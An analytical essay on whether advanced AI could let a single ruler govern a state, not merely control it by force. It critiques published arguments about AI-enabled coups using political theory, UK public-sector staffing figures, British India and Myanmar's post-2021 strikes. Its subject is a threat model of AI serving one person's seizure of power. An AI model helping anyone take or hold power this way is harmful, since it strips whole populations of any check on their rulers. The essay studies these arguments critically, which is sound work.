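# Coercive control versus the full work of governing a state with AI

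## Holding a country by force and running it

Coercive control of a country is the ability to stop its people resisting a ruler, by force, threat or surveillance. Governing the country is a larger job that includes administration, economic management, revenue, diplomacy and legitimacy, which is the belief among the ruled that a government has a right to their obedience. Rulers have often had coercive control without managing much of the rest, and political scientists have long studied this gap. It has drawn new interest because some writers now make the near-zero-headcount argument, that advanced AI could replace nearly everyone a ruler depends on and so let one person hold a state. Whether that person could also govern it is a separate question.

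To clear a square of protesters, a ruler needs enough armed force in one place for a few hours, and people or machines that will use it. The order is short, everyone can see whether it worked, and the protesters only have to leave.

Running a country includes the continuous work of keeping its ports, payroll and water systems going. A port needs pilots, crane drivers, dredging, customs papers that match the cargo, and foreign shipowners willing to send ships there. A payroll needs an accurate list of who works for the state, banks that can move the money, and a currency that still has value on payday. A water system needs power for the pumps, chlorine, spare parts, and someone who notices when the pressure drops in one district and reports it even when the news is unwelcome. Threats help less with this work than with controlling a public square. A soldier can force an engineer to go to the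 pumping station, but unless he understands pumps, he can't tell whether she is deliberately doing the job badly.

### Mann's two kinds of power

In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine bargaining with groups outside the state. Mann's example is the "Red Queen", who can have people beheaded on command, but only if they are nearby. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Modern states can tax income at source, call up records on almost anyone and enforce an order within the day nearly anywhere. Mann says no state before about 1850 could tax income at source without the consent of the taxpayer or his neighbours.

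Despotic and infrastructural power can each be high or low, which gives four types of state. The feudal type is low on both. A medieval European king governed through lords, clergy and towns, who controlled the means of governing and supplied them by contract. The imperial type, such as Rome, has high despotic power and low infrastructural power. The Roman emperor could do almost anything to a person within reach, but he relied on local notables for most of what happened elsewhere. Today's capitalist democracies come close to what Mann calls the bureaucratic type, which has low despotic power and high infrastructural power. The state reaches everywhere, but its leaders cannot simply take a critic's house. The authoritarian type is high on both, and the Soviet Union tended towards it. A ruler with an obedient machine army would have high despotic power, almost by definition, but whether his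 state resembled the Soviet Union or Rome would depend on how much infrastructural power it had.

Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He offers no figures, and the Soviet war economy is an awkward example. The Niskanen Center's *The numbers show governments that follow the law are actually stronger* reports a correlation that points the same way. Where leaders break the rules, governments do worse on a combined measure of administration, security and public finance, in autocracies as well as democracies. The correlation doesn't establish the direction of cause, since weak states may make it easier for leaders to break rules.

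According to Mann, an army can control daily behaviour only close to its own lines of communication, and only where there is enough surplus to supply it. It can still punish people much further away, so they hand over tribute and avoid open rebellion but otherwise carry on as before. Until Alexander's time, armies in the Near East could march only some 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies, and beyond that a ruler had to negotiate with local allies. Drones would remove the marching limit and widen the area a ruler can punish, but not necessarily the area he can administer. *State Infrastructural Power* identifies three separate readings of Mann's term (the capabilities of the central state, its reach across the territory, and its effects on society), and a ruler with a large data centre in his capital might have plenty of the first but little of the other two.

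Coercive control is close to despotic power but distinct from it. Despotic power concerns whom a ruler has to consult, while coercive control is a practical capacity. Much of that capacity is infrastructural, since secret police need records of where people live. Slater and Fenner (2011) list "coercing rivals" as an infrastructural task in *State Power and Staying Power*, alongside extracting revenue, registering citizens and making people dependent on the state. So a ruler who automates his police also has to automate, or inherit, at least some of the records they use.

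### Why armies find it easier to seize power than to govern

Soldiers are the closest historical example of rulers who have force and little else. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the political scientist Samuel Finer asked why armies do not rule everywhere, given that they are better organised than any civilian body, often enjoy public esteem and own nearly all the weapons. He answered that they lack both the technical skill to administer anything but a simple society and a moral title to rule.

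To show that soldiers lack the skills to govern alone, Finer looks first at cabinets. In Iraq in March 1961, soldiers held only 7 of the 16 posts, though the regime was commonly called a military dictatorship. In Pakistan they held 3 of 14. Peru tried an all-military cabinet in 1948, with colonels in charge of health, education and the treasury, and dropped it after two years. The Allied occupation of Germany and Italy after 1945 is the better test, because the occupiers had overwhelming force and a population anxious to cooperate. They still had to bring in civilians who knew law, finance, public health and transport, and even then they did well mainly at repairs. Replacing a broken water main was far simpler than choosing a suitable mayor, because the occupiers and the population could agree on what a good water main was.

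A government that has no title to rule and rests on strength alone invites a challenge from anyone who thinks he is stronger. Finer points to Iraq, which had six coups between 1936 and 1941. Forcing people to obey also takes a lot of time and effort. Finer imagines a village schoolmaster who can fill his classroom only by driving to each house, dragging the children out and beating a few of them to frighten the rest. He would have hardly any time left to teach, while a schoolmaster whose authority the children accept can teach nearly all day.

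Finer thought both of these weaknesses mattered in advanced societies, but not everywhere. An army can govern where the economy is simple and governing means little more than keeping order and providing roads, and its lack of legitimacy hardly matters where people have no attachment to civil institutions.

AI might make up for a shortage of skill more easily than for the lack of a title to rule. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect that artificial general intelligence could take over most of a government's desk-based tasks, while in-person welfare assessments and sensitive diplomacy may stay with people. They define artificial general intelligence as AI at the level of highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. If the schoolmaster had thirty tireless robots, he could have every child at a desk by nine and the whole day free, but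 whether the children learned anything would still depend at least partly on them. The robots would therefore change the part of Finer's argument that concerns the time and effort coercion takes, without settling whether people cooperate.

### Weber's definition of the state

Much thinking about the state puts force at the centre, and its usual source is *Politics as a Vocation* by the German sociologist Max Weber (1919). Weber held that a state can be defined only by the means peculiar to it, not by its ends. What makes a group of people a state, on his definition, is that it has made good its claim to "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory.

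The word "legitimate" in that sentence excludes a gang that merely has the most guns. But the definition doesn't cover what the state does. A government that kept order and was accepted as legitimate but did nothing about water, wages or trade would meet the definition as fully as Sweden does. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, object on these grounds to measuring modern states by the monopoly of force alone.

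Weber did not think force was enough. In the same lecture, he calls it neither the normal nor the only means of the state, and says lasting rule needs continuous administration, which requires material resources and an obedient staff. In his account, the staff stay loyal to the ruler ultimately because they fear losing pay and honour. A ruler would not have to give machines either, which is a large part of why an automated state appeals to someone who wants to rule alone.

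### The five governing functions

Lists of what governments do vary with the purpose of the list. Mann names four persistent activities: internal order, defence, communications (in which he includes coinage and weights and measures) and economic redistribution. The European Central Bank sets out the ten headings that official statistics use for public spending, including defence and education. Neither list has separate entries for revenue, diplomacy or legitimacy, three of the areas where a ruler with plenty of force might still fail. The five functions below are therefore based on the work such a ruler would have to get done.

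Administration means carrying out decisions by keeping registers, paying staff, inspecting, licensing, and running the water supply and the schools. Hanson and Sigman list its requirements, including competent officials, good records, ways to monitor and coordinate the work, and reach across the territory. Economic management covers the currency, the budget, trade rules and, in some states, direct orders about who produces what.

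A government raises revenue by collecting taxes, customs duties and royalties, and by borrowing. Taxing incomes takes far more record-keeping than taxing imports or collecting rent from a mine, as Hanson and Sigman note, so a government can be rich and still be bad at taxing. *Gradual Disempowerment (2025)*, a paper on how AI might slowly weaken people's control over their institutions, argues that in democratic states even maintaining order and collecting taxes depend on widespread voluntary compliance.

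Diplomacy means getting other governments to do things they could refuse, such as opening a market, extending a loan or respecting a border. A ruler's police have no power over those governments. Much of diplomacy depends on recognition, which is other governments' acceptance that an entity is a state or that a particular group is its government. Weber traced legitimacy to tradition, personal devotion to a leader or belief in legal rules. A government gains or loses legitimacy largely through how it does its other work.

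| Function | What it produces | How failure shows | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Services, records, decisions carried out | Dry taps, unpaid wages, useless registers | Days or weeks for water and pay; years for records |
| Economic management | Usable money, steady supplies | Shortages, rising prices, worn-out plant | Weeks or months; years for neglected investment |
| Revenue | The means to pay for the rest | Arrears, heavy borrowing, printed money | Months; far longer with oil or reserves |
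| Diplomacy | Trade, credit, treaties, recognition | Blocked payments, closed embassies, absent investors | Days after a rupture; years for lost investment |
| Legitimacy | Obedience with no guard present | Evasion and slow work, then open defiance | Often hidden for years |

These delays are approximate, and reserves of any kind lengthen them. A treasury with two years of reserves can hide a broken tax office for about two years. A regime that has just taken over can therefore appear to be governing the country for some time while it lives on what the last government left behind.

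Budgets give a rough idea of how much of a state's work is coercion. Defence took 1.3% of GDP in the European Union in 2023, or 2.7% of all government spending, according to Keep Talking Greece's *Greece among EU countries with the highest defence expenditure* (2025), a news report of official figures. Public order and safety, which includes courts and fire brigades as well as police and prisons, took another 1.7% of GDP, according to Eurostat's *Government expenditure on public order and safety* (2025). Together they make up about 6% of EU government spending, so automating every soldier, police officer and judge would still leave most of what governments pay for. Social protection, mostly pensions and benefits, took 39.9% in 2021, according to Eurostat's *Government expenditure by function*. The share spent on coercion could be higher elsewhere, since the EU is rich and at peace and a dictator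 could cancel the pensions. Cost is also a poor guide to importance, since a foreign ministry is cheap but hard to do without.

### If the machines obey

We assume from here on that the machines enforcing the ruler's orders obey him, and do not mutiny, refuse to fire or defect to a rival. This is generous to the ruler, since current methods of controlling AI systems are imperfect, but it sets aside a large and separate debate about whether anyone could command such an army at all.

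Some evidence supports the view that an AI able to hold a country by force could also run it. Hanson and Sigman distinguish the capacities to coerce, to administer and to extract revenue. They tried to measure the three separately in data for 1960 to 2015, using 21 indicators ranging from soldiers per capita to the share of tax that comes from incomes, but only a model with a single underlying quantity gave stable results. They explain that each capacity supports the others, since taxes pay for police, police back up tax collectors, and both need clerks. A defender of the near-zero-headcount argument could add that an AI able to run a police force could probably run a tax office too, since both jobs consist largely of handling information and acting on it.

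However, the result describes what usually goes together, and it comes from states where human officials, paid from the same treasury, did all of these jobs. Machines that supply force without needing clerks and taxpayers might break the pattern. The result also allows for exceptions, and a country with a strong army and a weak civil service is the kind of exception that matters here.

Obedience also covers only the people under a ruler's orders. To know which orders to give, he still needs people or machines to tell him accurately how the harvest or the currency is doing. And he needs cooperation from people outside his chain of command. Farmers must plant more than they eat, firms must invest, and foreign banks must clear his payments. He can threaten the farmers and firms, with mixed results, but his threats don't reach the banks. We can't work out from the definition of an obedient machine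 how much of this work AI could replace and how much it would only monitor.

Bullock and colleagues describe a small case that supports both sides. A government adopted a fraud-detection system that flagged fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. Replacing the department with software might well have fixed the delays and inconsistency, but it would not have created any real firms to tax.

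## The argument that AI could replace everyone a ruler needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a detailed version of the argument that a ruler with AI could need almost no people. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. Most of the report is about how a small group could take power and how to prevent it, but part of it covers what happens after someone has taken power. The argument there has roughly the following steps.

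1. Every ruler today, dictators included, depends on other people. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out decisions, and a broad workforce keeps the economy going.
2. Those people can refuse to cooperate, and this limits what a ruler can do.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers, the civil servants and the other workers.
4. Developers could make that AI loyal to one person.
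5. A ruler with such AI could replace anyone who strikes or disobeys, and eventually even the supporters who helped him.

Conclusion: one person could hold a state with almost no human helpers, possibly indefinitely.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Weber's ruler needed an obedient staff, and Finer's officers needed civilians who understood finance and public health. Premise 4 assumes obedience, which is already granted here. Premise 3 combines the coercion claim, that AI could do the work of soldiers, police and informers, with the governing claim, that it could also perform the five governing functions. If only the coercion claim is true, the ruler could punish strikers but not replace them, and premise 5 would fail.

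### The abilities the argument assumes

Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter most for taking political control: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. Through robots, this AI can also fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Forethought says this is far beyond the AI available at the time of writing, but reports that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years.

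Part of the claim that AI could govern is therefore an assumption of the argument, since AI that is better than the best human administrators can obviously administer. But administration is the only one of the five governing functions on the list. Persuasion is relevant to legitimacy and diplomacy but is not the same as either. Economic management and revenue are not on the list, although the authors expect such AI to bring in trillions of dollars for whoever runs it.

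Public administration also gets little attention in the rest of the report. A shorter list in the summary leaves it out. An appendix mentions AI that could do the work of civil servants, lawyers and lobbyists, but the dangers it describes are landslide election victories, clever alliances and good strategic advice. This focus is reasonable in a report about coups, but the report therefore assumes that AI could run a government and gives most of its attention to other things.

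They do argue that AI could supply a vast quantity of labour. They estimate that if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. In their worked example, 1 to 10 billion copies each work about five times as many hours as a person, equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. A copy might also do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

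### Which parts of the argument need a working government

Some of what Forethought describes needs only the coercion claim, and some of it makes no sense without the governing claim.

| What the argument describes | What the AI has to do | Claim needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot soldiers obey one person | Fight, guard, disperse crowds | Coercion |
| The state watches, censors and targets opponents | Search records, flag people, block messages | Coercion |
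| Loyal AI replaces officials who might refuse or leak | Whatever those officials did | Depends on the official |
| Strikes become ineffective | The strikers' jobs | Governing, unless only soldiers or police strike |
| The ruler replaces all humans, close allies included | Everything the state does | Governing |
| The state lives on taxes from AI projects | Produce enough wealth to tax | Governing |

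The two claims are easiest to confuse in the row about officials. Forethought treats government employees mainly as a check on the ruler, because they use discretion, sometimes refuse orders they think are illegitimate, and can go to the press. Replacing them with loyal AI removes that check. But officials also do a job. If software replaces a censor who resigns in protest, the ruler gains a more reliable censor, and the coercion claim covers this case. If a customs officer resigns, the ruler is rid of a possible troublemaker, but incoming ships still have to be cleared.

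Strikes show the difference between coercion and governing more clearly. The report's summary suggests that civil disobedience and strikes "might be rendered ineffective" because AI workers would take over from people. Armed drones can break up a picket line outside a power station, and could perhaps frighten some of the engineers back inside, but the strike still matters unless something else can run the turbines. The claim about strikes therefore depends on the claim that AI could do the full work of governing. For strikes in private industry it goes further, because AI would also have to replace workers the state never employed.

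Davidson made the point more directly in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He described a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers had needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function well, he said, and sufficiently powerful AI might make it possible to replace those people. This possibility concerns the work of governing, so it also answers Finer's point that an army could seize a country and then not know how to run it.

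In the same AXRP interview, Davidson described how an ordinary coup ends. He said the hard part is over once everyone accepts who is in charge, and what remains is more like filling in the details of how the new bodies relate to each other. That is often true because most civil servants keep working under the new ruler, though civil servants in Myanmar went on strike after the 2021 coup. A ruler who plans to govern without civil servants can't treat their work as a detail.

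### Other versions of the argument

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the problems that very fast AI progress might bring, makes the governing claim conditionally. It argues that dictators currently need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but that this would stop being true "if key functions of the state could be performed by AI" that follows the dictator's commands. The next sentence turns to an automated army and police force that could suppress uprisings, and the passage says no more about administration. The paper therefore states the governing claim but gives reasons only for the coercion claim. A few paragraphs later, in a discussion of how regimes might fix their values in place, it drops the condition and says that loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies "mean" that leaders can rely on far fewer supporters.

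*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites *The Logic of Political Survival*, a well-known work of political science by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for the idea that dictators depend on a coalition. In that theory, a leader's coalition consists of the people whose support keeps him in office. A general or a rich businessman may belong to it, but most tax office staff do not. AI could plausibly free a ruler from having to buy the general's support and still leave him needing someone to do the tax office's work. The argument that AI could replace nearly everyone a ruler needs holds only if both groups become unnecessary, and evidence about supporters doesn't settle whether AI could replace staff.

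Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It implies, but does not state, that AI could do the work of governing. It describes scenarios where a small group takes over a government using only AI workforces, and a government run by AI preserves a dictator's values after his death. Its explanation of why resistance would fail depends on full automation. If machines do all economic and military work, people have no labour to withhold and no force to use, so strikes and uprisings would be ineffective.

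The profile's main evidence is the number of people large projects need today. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. AI might let small groups do things on this scale without persuading a large staff that the project is a good idea. These comparisons are useful, but both organisations relied on outsiders. The US Treasury paid the Manhattan Project's bills, and Amazon has customers, courts and public roads. A state has to provide much of this for itself.

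80,000 Hours also reports a survey of top AI researchers, taken before much of the recent progress in AI. The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could automate all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions sound nearly identical, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on wording, and neither date deserves much trust. The difference in wording is still relevant, because "tasks" may bring to mind a form or a calculation, and "occupations" a judge or a headteacher.

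### Replacing soldiers and replacing clerks

The best reply for the argument's defenders is that AI able to replace soldiers could probably replace clerks too. A robot infantryman has to cross rubble, open doors, distinguish armed people from unarmed ones, and adapt when the plan goes wrong. Assessing a pension claim looks easy by comparison, and current AI is much further along with office work than with robot infantry.

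The strength of this reply depends on what replaces the soldiers. If general-purpose robots running general-purpose AI replace them, the same factories and software could probably supply the ruler with clerks and plumbers as well. But he doesn't need machines that can do everything a soldier does. Cameras, phone records and armed drones might be enough to keep people off the streets, but they couldn't dredge a harbour, and having them wouldn't show that AI could replace his clerks. AI could therefore give a ruler enough force to control people years before it could do the rest of the state's work.

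If the ruler has general-purpose AI, the argument is very strong for desk work, such as calculating tax bills, paying salaries, drafting regulations or checking permits. Labour would not be scarce. A billion AI copies, the low end of Forethought's worked example, would be about 160 times the number of people who work for the British state, although the copies would belong to AI companies and not automatically to the ruler.

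One objection is that a ruler could not replace a striking tax office over a weekend, because software needs access to the records and somebody has to know which records are wrong. Forethought accepts that full automation won't happen overnight, but expects governments to bring AI into their offices anyway, to save money and improve services. In that case, AI might already have been doing most of the work for years by the time the staff walked out.

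The reply is also fairly strong on physical work. A robot that can search a house can probably learn to repair the boiler. At $18 an hour, a million robots working 2,000 hours a year each would cost about $36 billion a year, and at $1 an hour about $2 billion. A government of Britain's size could afford either sum. Getting the robots would be harder, because they need motors, batteries, chips and a steady supply of spare parts, and most countries would have to import at least some of these. A ruler who replaced his workers with robots might therefore come to depend on foreign suppliers, over whom his police have no authority.

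AI could greatly speed up thinking, but that would not speed up all work equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about science, where research that depends on slow or expensive experiments would gain less than mathematics. The same presumably applies to government. AI could design a new reservoir in an afternoon, but the concrete would still take weeks to harden and the reservoir a rainy season to fill.

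The reply is weakest for jobs that depend on a standing other people accept. An ambassador can deliver a message because the host government has agreed to receive her. A central banker's promise about inflation has an effect only if lenders and shopkeepers believe it. A judge can end a quarrel between two families if both will accept her ruling as final. AI might write a better diplomatic note than any human ambassador, but the host government could still return it unopened. The Allied occupiers in Finer's account had this trouble with mayors, because they could easily appoint them but could not make them suitable.

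Defenders of the argument can answer that the AI might talk people into accepting the ruler, since Forethought assumes superhuman persuasion. This could work quite well on a population that hears from nobody else. It would probably work less well on foreign governments and banks, which have their own interests, legal departments, and AI to advise them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson expected that a president with a robot army would avoid using more force than necessary, because he would still benefit from people supporting his leadership and seeing it as legitimate. This suggests Davidson thinks the acceptance of others would still have value to a ruler who could use persuasion or force.

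The other answer is that the ruler might not need anyone's acceptance. If machines grow the food, make the goods and build more machines, he has no use for investors, taxpayers or a trusted currency. This is the condition in 80,000 Hours' sentence about strikes, and it is the strongest form of the argument because it removes the need for the work that AI can't do. But besides replacing his staff, the ruler would need a complete automated economy under his control, with its own mines, fuel and chip factories, or a country so powerful that foreigners have to trade on its terms. Forethought raises the possibility that whoever takes over the leading AI country could go on to control the rest of the world. That might remove the need for diplomacy, but it wouldn't help the ruler of a middling country who buys his AI from abroad.

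### How many people a modern state employs

The UK illustrates the size of the job. Its public sector employed 6.21 million people in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Public sector employment, UK* (2026). The National Health Service (NHS) employed 2.07 million of them and the Civil Service 557,000.

The headline figures do not count soldiers, police, prison staff or school staff separately, so the numbers here are estimates. The regular armed forces have roughly 145,000 people, the police forces of the four nations about 270,000 including civilian staff, and the publicly run prisons about 50,000. State schools employ around 1.5 million. The police estimate is probably a little low as a headcount, because the Home Office's *Police workforce England and Wales 30 September 2025* gives its headline figures as full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as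 one, whereas the ONS counts each person.

| Group | People (approximate) | Share of public employees |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, police and prison staff | 470,000 | 7–8% |
| Everyone else | 5.7 million | 92–93% |
| Everyone else, without the NHS and state schools | 2.2 million | 35% |

The coercion claim covers the work of the 470,000 soldiers, police and prison staff. If AI replaced all of them, more than nine in ten of the state's employees would remain, with the same opportunities to refuse. Even if the estimate of 470,000 were off by 100,000 in either direction, soldiers, police and prison staff would still make up about 6% to 9% of state employees.

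For the governing claim to hold in full, AI would have to replace all 5.7 million people, so that the ruler could run the same state Britain has now. But a ruler who didn't depend on voters or on a healthy, educated workforce might choose to close the hospitals and schools, which would leave about 3.6 million fewer people to replace. He would lose much of what makes people tolerate a government, but he could use his machines to deal with the protests.

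Even this ruler would have 2.2 million jobs to fill or abolish, nearly five times as many as in the army, police and prisons together. They include tax inspectors, border officials, court clerks, firefighters, and the council staff who look after roads, rubbish and elderly people living alone. If he cut further and kept only the Civil Service, he would still have to replace about as many people as there are soldiers, police and prison staff combined. That Civil Service count excludes prison officers, most of whom are civil servants.

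These totals leave out many people the state depends on. England's water companies and most family doctors' surgeries are private, so their staff are not counted. ONS puts public employees at 18.0% of everyone in work, which implies that about 28 million people work outside the public sector. They pay most of the taxes, and the claim that AI could make strikes ineffective applies to them too.

A headcount measures how much work there is, not how hard it would be to automate. AI might replace 100,000 people who process forms more easily than the few hundred who negotiate with other governments or persuade investors to buy the country's debt. A ruler also wouldn't need one machine for each person, since software can run continuously. Still, the British figures show that a ruler who replaced everyone doing coercive work would have replaced only a small part of the people needed to govern.

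### British India

British India looks like a counterexample. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, which held the senior posts, had roughly a thousand members, nearly all of them British. The 1901 census counted about 294 million people in India, or one senior official for every 290,000 inhabitants. If a thousand people could rule India without computers and mostly without telephones, one man ruling with a billion AI clerks might not seem so far-fetched.

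But the thousand were only the top layer. India had more than 550 princely states, whose rulers governed more than a fifth of the population under British supervision. The rest of the country was divided into about 250 districts, averaging more than 900,000 people each. In each district one officer, usually a member of the Indian Civil Service, was responsible for collecting the land tax, keeping order and trying criminal cases. He could do this because he had Indian subordinates at every level down to the village accountant, who knew which family farmed which field, and the village watchman. There were hundreds of thousands of these subordinates across India. An army of more than 200,000, about two-thirds of it Indian, backed them.

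The British record in India therefore supports one part of the near-zero-headcount argument. Very few people can direct a large state, even if they are foreigners with no popular mandate. The record doesn't support the idea that few people are needed to do the work, because the colonial government needed an enormous staff even with low standards. It spent little on schools, and only about one Indian in twenty could read in 1901, so it was somewhat like the state a ruler would have after abandoning Britain's schools and hospitals.

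AI could perhaps replace a government's clerks and accountants, which the British in India had no means of doing. In 1920 Mohandas Gandhi launched a campaign of non-cooperation that asked Indians to leave government schools, courts and eventually government posts. Most officials stayed in their jobs, and British rule lasted until 1947. If AI had done the officials' work, Gandhi would have had no officials to ask to resign. But the campaign was also meant to end with peasants refusing to pay their taxes, a step he called off in February 1922 after a mob killed a group of policemen. Automating the tax office would not have protected the British against that, because their revenue would still have depended on the crops peasants grew.

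## Myanmar since 2021: a coup without the civil service

In 2021 several hundred thousand officials in Myanmar answered a call similar to Gandhi's call to resign, which few Indian officials had answered a century earlier. Before dawn on 1 February the army, under Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, arrested the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, and many others in her party, which had won a general election three months earlier. The same day a senior member of the party called for non-violent resistance and cited Gandhi's movement. Hospital staff began refusing to work the next day, according to New Mandala's anonymous briefing *The Centrality of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) in Myanmar’s Post-Coup Era* (2021). Teachers, rail workers, bank clerks, dockworkers and local administrators joined them over the following weeks, in what became known as the civil disobedience movement.

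The army hardly split. By the end of August about 2,500 soldiers and police had joined the movement, according to people who were helping them. Myanmar had 84,000 police, and *The Cost of the Coup* (2021), a briefing by the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, puts the military at 300,000 to 350,000 personnel. Well under 1% of the armed forces and police had defected, while about two in five civil servants had gone on strike. So Myanmar is a fairly close match for the case of a ruler whose forces obey him, although soldiers can lose battles that a machine army might win.

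| Group | Share that joined | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | About 90% | First month | Local news outlets |
| University staff (35,000) | 60% | By early May 2021 | Teachers' federation |
| School staff (450,000) | 27% | By early May 2021 | Teachers' federation |
| Ward offices in some townships of Yangon and Mandalay | Up to 100% | First months | New Mandala |
| All civil servants (about 1 million) | About 41% | February to August 2021 | National Unity Government |
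| Soldiers and police | Under 1% | By end of August 2021 | People helping defectors |

The National Unity Government (NUG), the parallel government set up by the ousted lawmakers, had a reason to overstate participation. Its total of 410,000 also includes everyone who had taken part at any point since the coup. Other figures were even higher. Khoo Thwe (2021) reported in *Public sector strike shakes military junta* that in late February a United Nations rapporteur put the share of state employees on strike at three-quarters.

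Some strikers stayed out much longer than others. Most large banks had reopened by about June, and some hospital staff went back in July when a severe wave of Covid arrived. Others never returned. The NUG said that more than 110,000 civil servants were still on strike in June 2025, according to the Burmese broadcaster DVB.

### Vaccinations, cash and village offices

The share of children who received their third dose of diphtheria vaccine fell from 84% in 2020 to 37% in 2021. *Struggling to resume childhood vaccination during war in Myanmar* attributes the collapse of the vaccination programme to the imprisonment of its director and the flight of other staff. The army said its own doctors and nurses would restore the health service, but they could not. In July 2021 state media reported around 300 Covid deaths a day nationwide, while independent outlets that had asked volunteer undertakers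 estimated at least 600 a day in Yangon alone. The regime may have been hiding the true number, or it may not have known the number because so few people were working in its hospitals.

Schools did no better. When the army tried to reopen them in June, about 90% of the country's 9 million pupils did not enrol.

Banking stopped even faster. Crisis Group found in April that most branches were shut and that payroll, interbank transfers and international payments barely worked. Firms could not reliably pay suppliers or staff, and Crisis Group judged that the movement did more damage through the banks than in any other way. Dawn's *Myanmar’s crumbling economy runs low on cash* reported that by May people were queuing outside branches from four in the morning, because only the first 15 or 30 received a token to withdraw cash. The central bank capped personal withdrawals at 2 million kyat a week,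 roughly $1,200, and most banks set stricter limits. Anyone who needed more could transfer money electronically to a broker, who paid out banknotes minus a fee of 3% to 13%, according to the World Bank's *Myanmar Economic Monitor* (2021).

The third function, local administration, depends on the General Administration Department, which registers people and land, gathers population data and collects taxes, according to the local news agency DMG (2024). Many of its staff are retired soldiers, which should have made it the army's most dependable office. But after the coup, many ward and village administrators closed their offices and put up posters to announce that they had joined the strike. Where whole townships did this, according to New Mandala, the army was left without any information.

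The army then appointed new administrators. In Ann, a township in the west, it installed 37 on 1 April 2021, and seven of them soon tried to resign, according to BNI's *Military-appointed administrators submit resignations in Ann Twsp*. One was a 65-year-old with high blood pressure who had learned of his appointment by telephone. Myanmar Now's *Dozens of junta-appointed administrators resign after threats from resistance fighters* reports that the army counted 102 local administrators killed as of 9 September. In Kayan township, near Yangon, a resistance commander claimed that ward and village government had stopped completely, although the army had sent one or two replacements, according to Myanmar Now's *Kayan Township hit by wave of resignations*.

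### How the army tried to get the work done

At first the army told strikers they could return without punishment, and gave promotions and benefits to those who had kept working. Within weeks it turned to force. Ministries set deadlines and demanded that strikers repay two months' salary advanced during the pandemic. Soldiers and police evicted about 1,000 rail workers and their families from state housing. By 22 May the regime had suspended about 145,000 teachers and lecturers, slightly more than the teachers' federation had counted on strike. It charged at least 600 health workers with a crime that carries up to three years in prison, and told private clinics not to hire doctors who had joined the movement.

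These measures worked against each other. Evictions and hunger probably pushed some people back to work, but schools could not use the teachers who had been suspended. New Mandala reported that the arrest of well-known doctors and the beating of ambulance crews persuaded many younger health workers to stay away. Crisis Group found that some people in Yangon were staying at home because they were afraid of the soldiers in the streets, whatever they thought of the strike.

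The army ordered private banks to reopen or face fines and even nationalisation. The threats failed because the banks couldn't make their clerks come to work. Talk of nationalisation also gave customers another reason to withdraw their money. The order was meant to end the panic, but soldiers spread it by raiding open branches to arrest angry depositors.

The regime also tried to replace the strikers. In July 2021 it was appealing for medical workers, engineers and IT specialists because it lacked staff to run utilities and collect taxes, as the Taipei Times (2021) reported. It also moved its own officers into civilian jobs. More than 280 transferred in 2023 and another 50 by May 2024, according to BNI's *Many Myanmar junta officers transferring to civil service*. Myanmar Now's *19 military officers selected for management roles* describes a group sent to help run a state bank with 315 branches.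 There were earlier transfers as well, but these roughly 330 officers amounted to fewer than one for every thousand strikers. The army could supply managers but had few people for routine jobs, a weakness Finer had identified in military governments sixty years earlier.

The regime later invited strikers to come back, but some were wary. One told DVB that he expected to be prosecuted if he came forward, and a regime employee said police had arrested a friend when he asked for the letter of recommendation he needed to return. The opposition also made going back risky. Frontier Myanmar's *Purity or pragmatism* reports that a council of resistance groups proposed permanently banning from state jobs senior officials who had stayed at work or returned to it.

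The number of strikers fell from 410,000 in 2021 to 110,000 in 2025, which suggests that about 300,000 people left the strike. Nobody seems to know how many returned to their old jobs and how many emigrated, found private work or joined the armed resistance.

### How much of the country the army administers

Estimates of the army's territory differ widely, partly because large areas have no settled ruler. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil War in Myanmar* cites a 2024 BBC investigation that gave the army 21% of the country and its opponents 42%, leaving more than a third contested. SWP (2026), a German research institute, put the army's share at 30 to 40% in February 2026. *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026), by the research group ISP-Myanmar, estimated that resistance forces held about 38% at the end of 2025. The New York Times' *Myanmar’s Civil War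 Started With a Coup 5 Years Ago* (2026) gave rebel militias more than half. So the army probably administers about a third of the land. Its share of the population is larger because it holds the biggest cities.

By the middle of 2026 the army had retaken 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, but only about 9% of the lost territory, according to ISP-Myanmar's *MAF’s Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026). Retaking towns has proved easier than running them. ACLED, which records armed conflict worldwide, found in *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* that the army could not assert effective control over the places it had recently recaptured, where returning residents had limited services. In northern Shan State the regime holds mainly the urban centres, while both it and the ethnic armies try to administer the countryside, according to BNI's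 *Junta retakes 11.3 percent of lost northern Shan State territories*.

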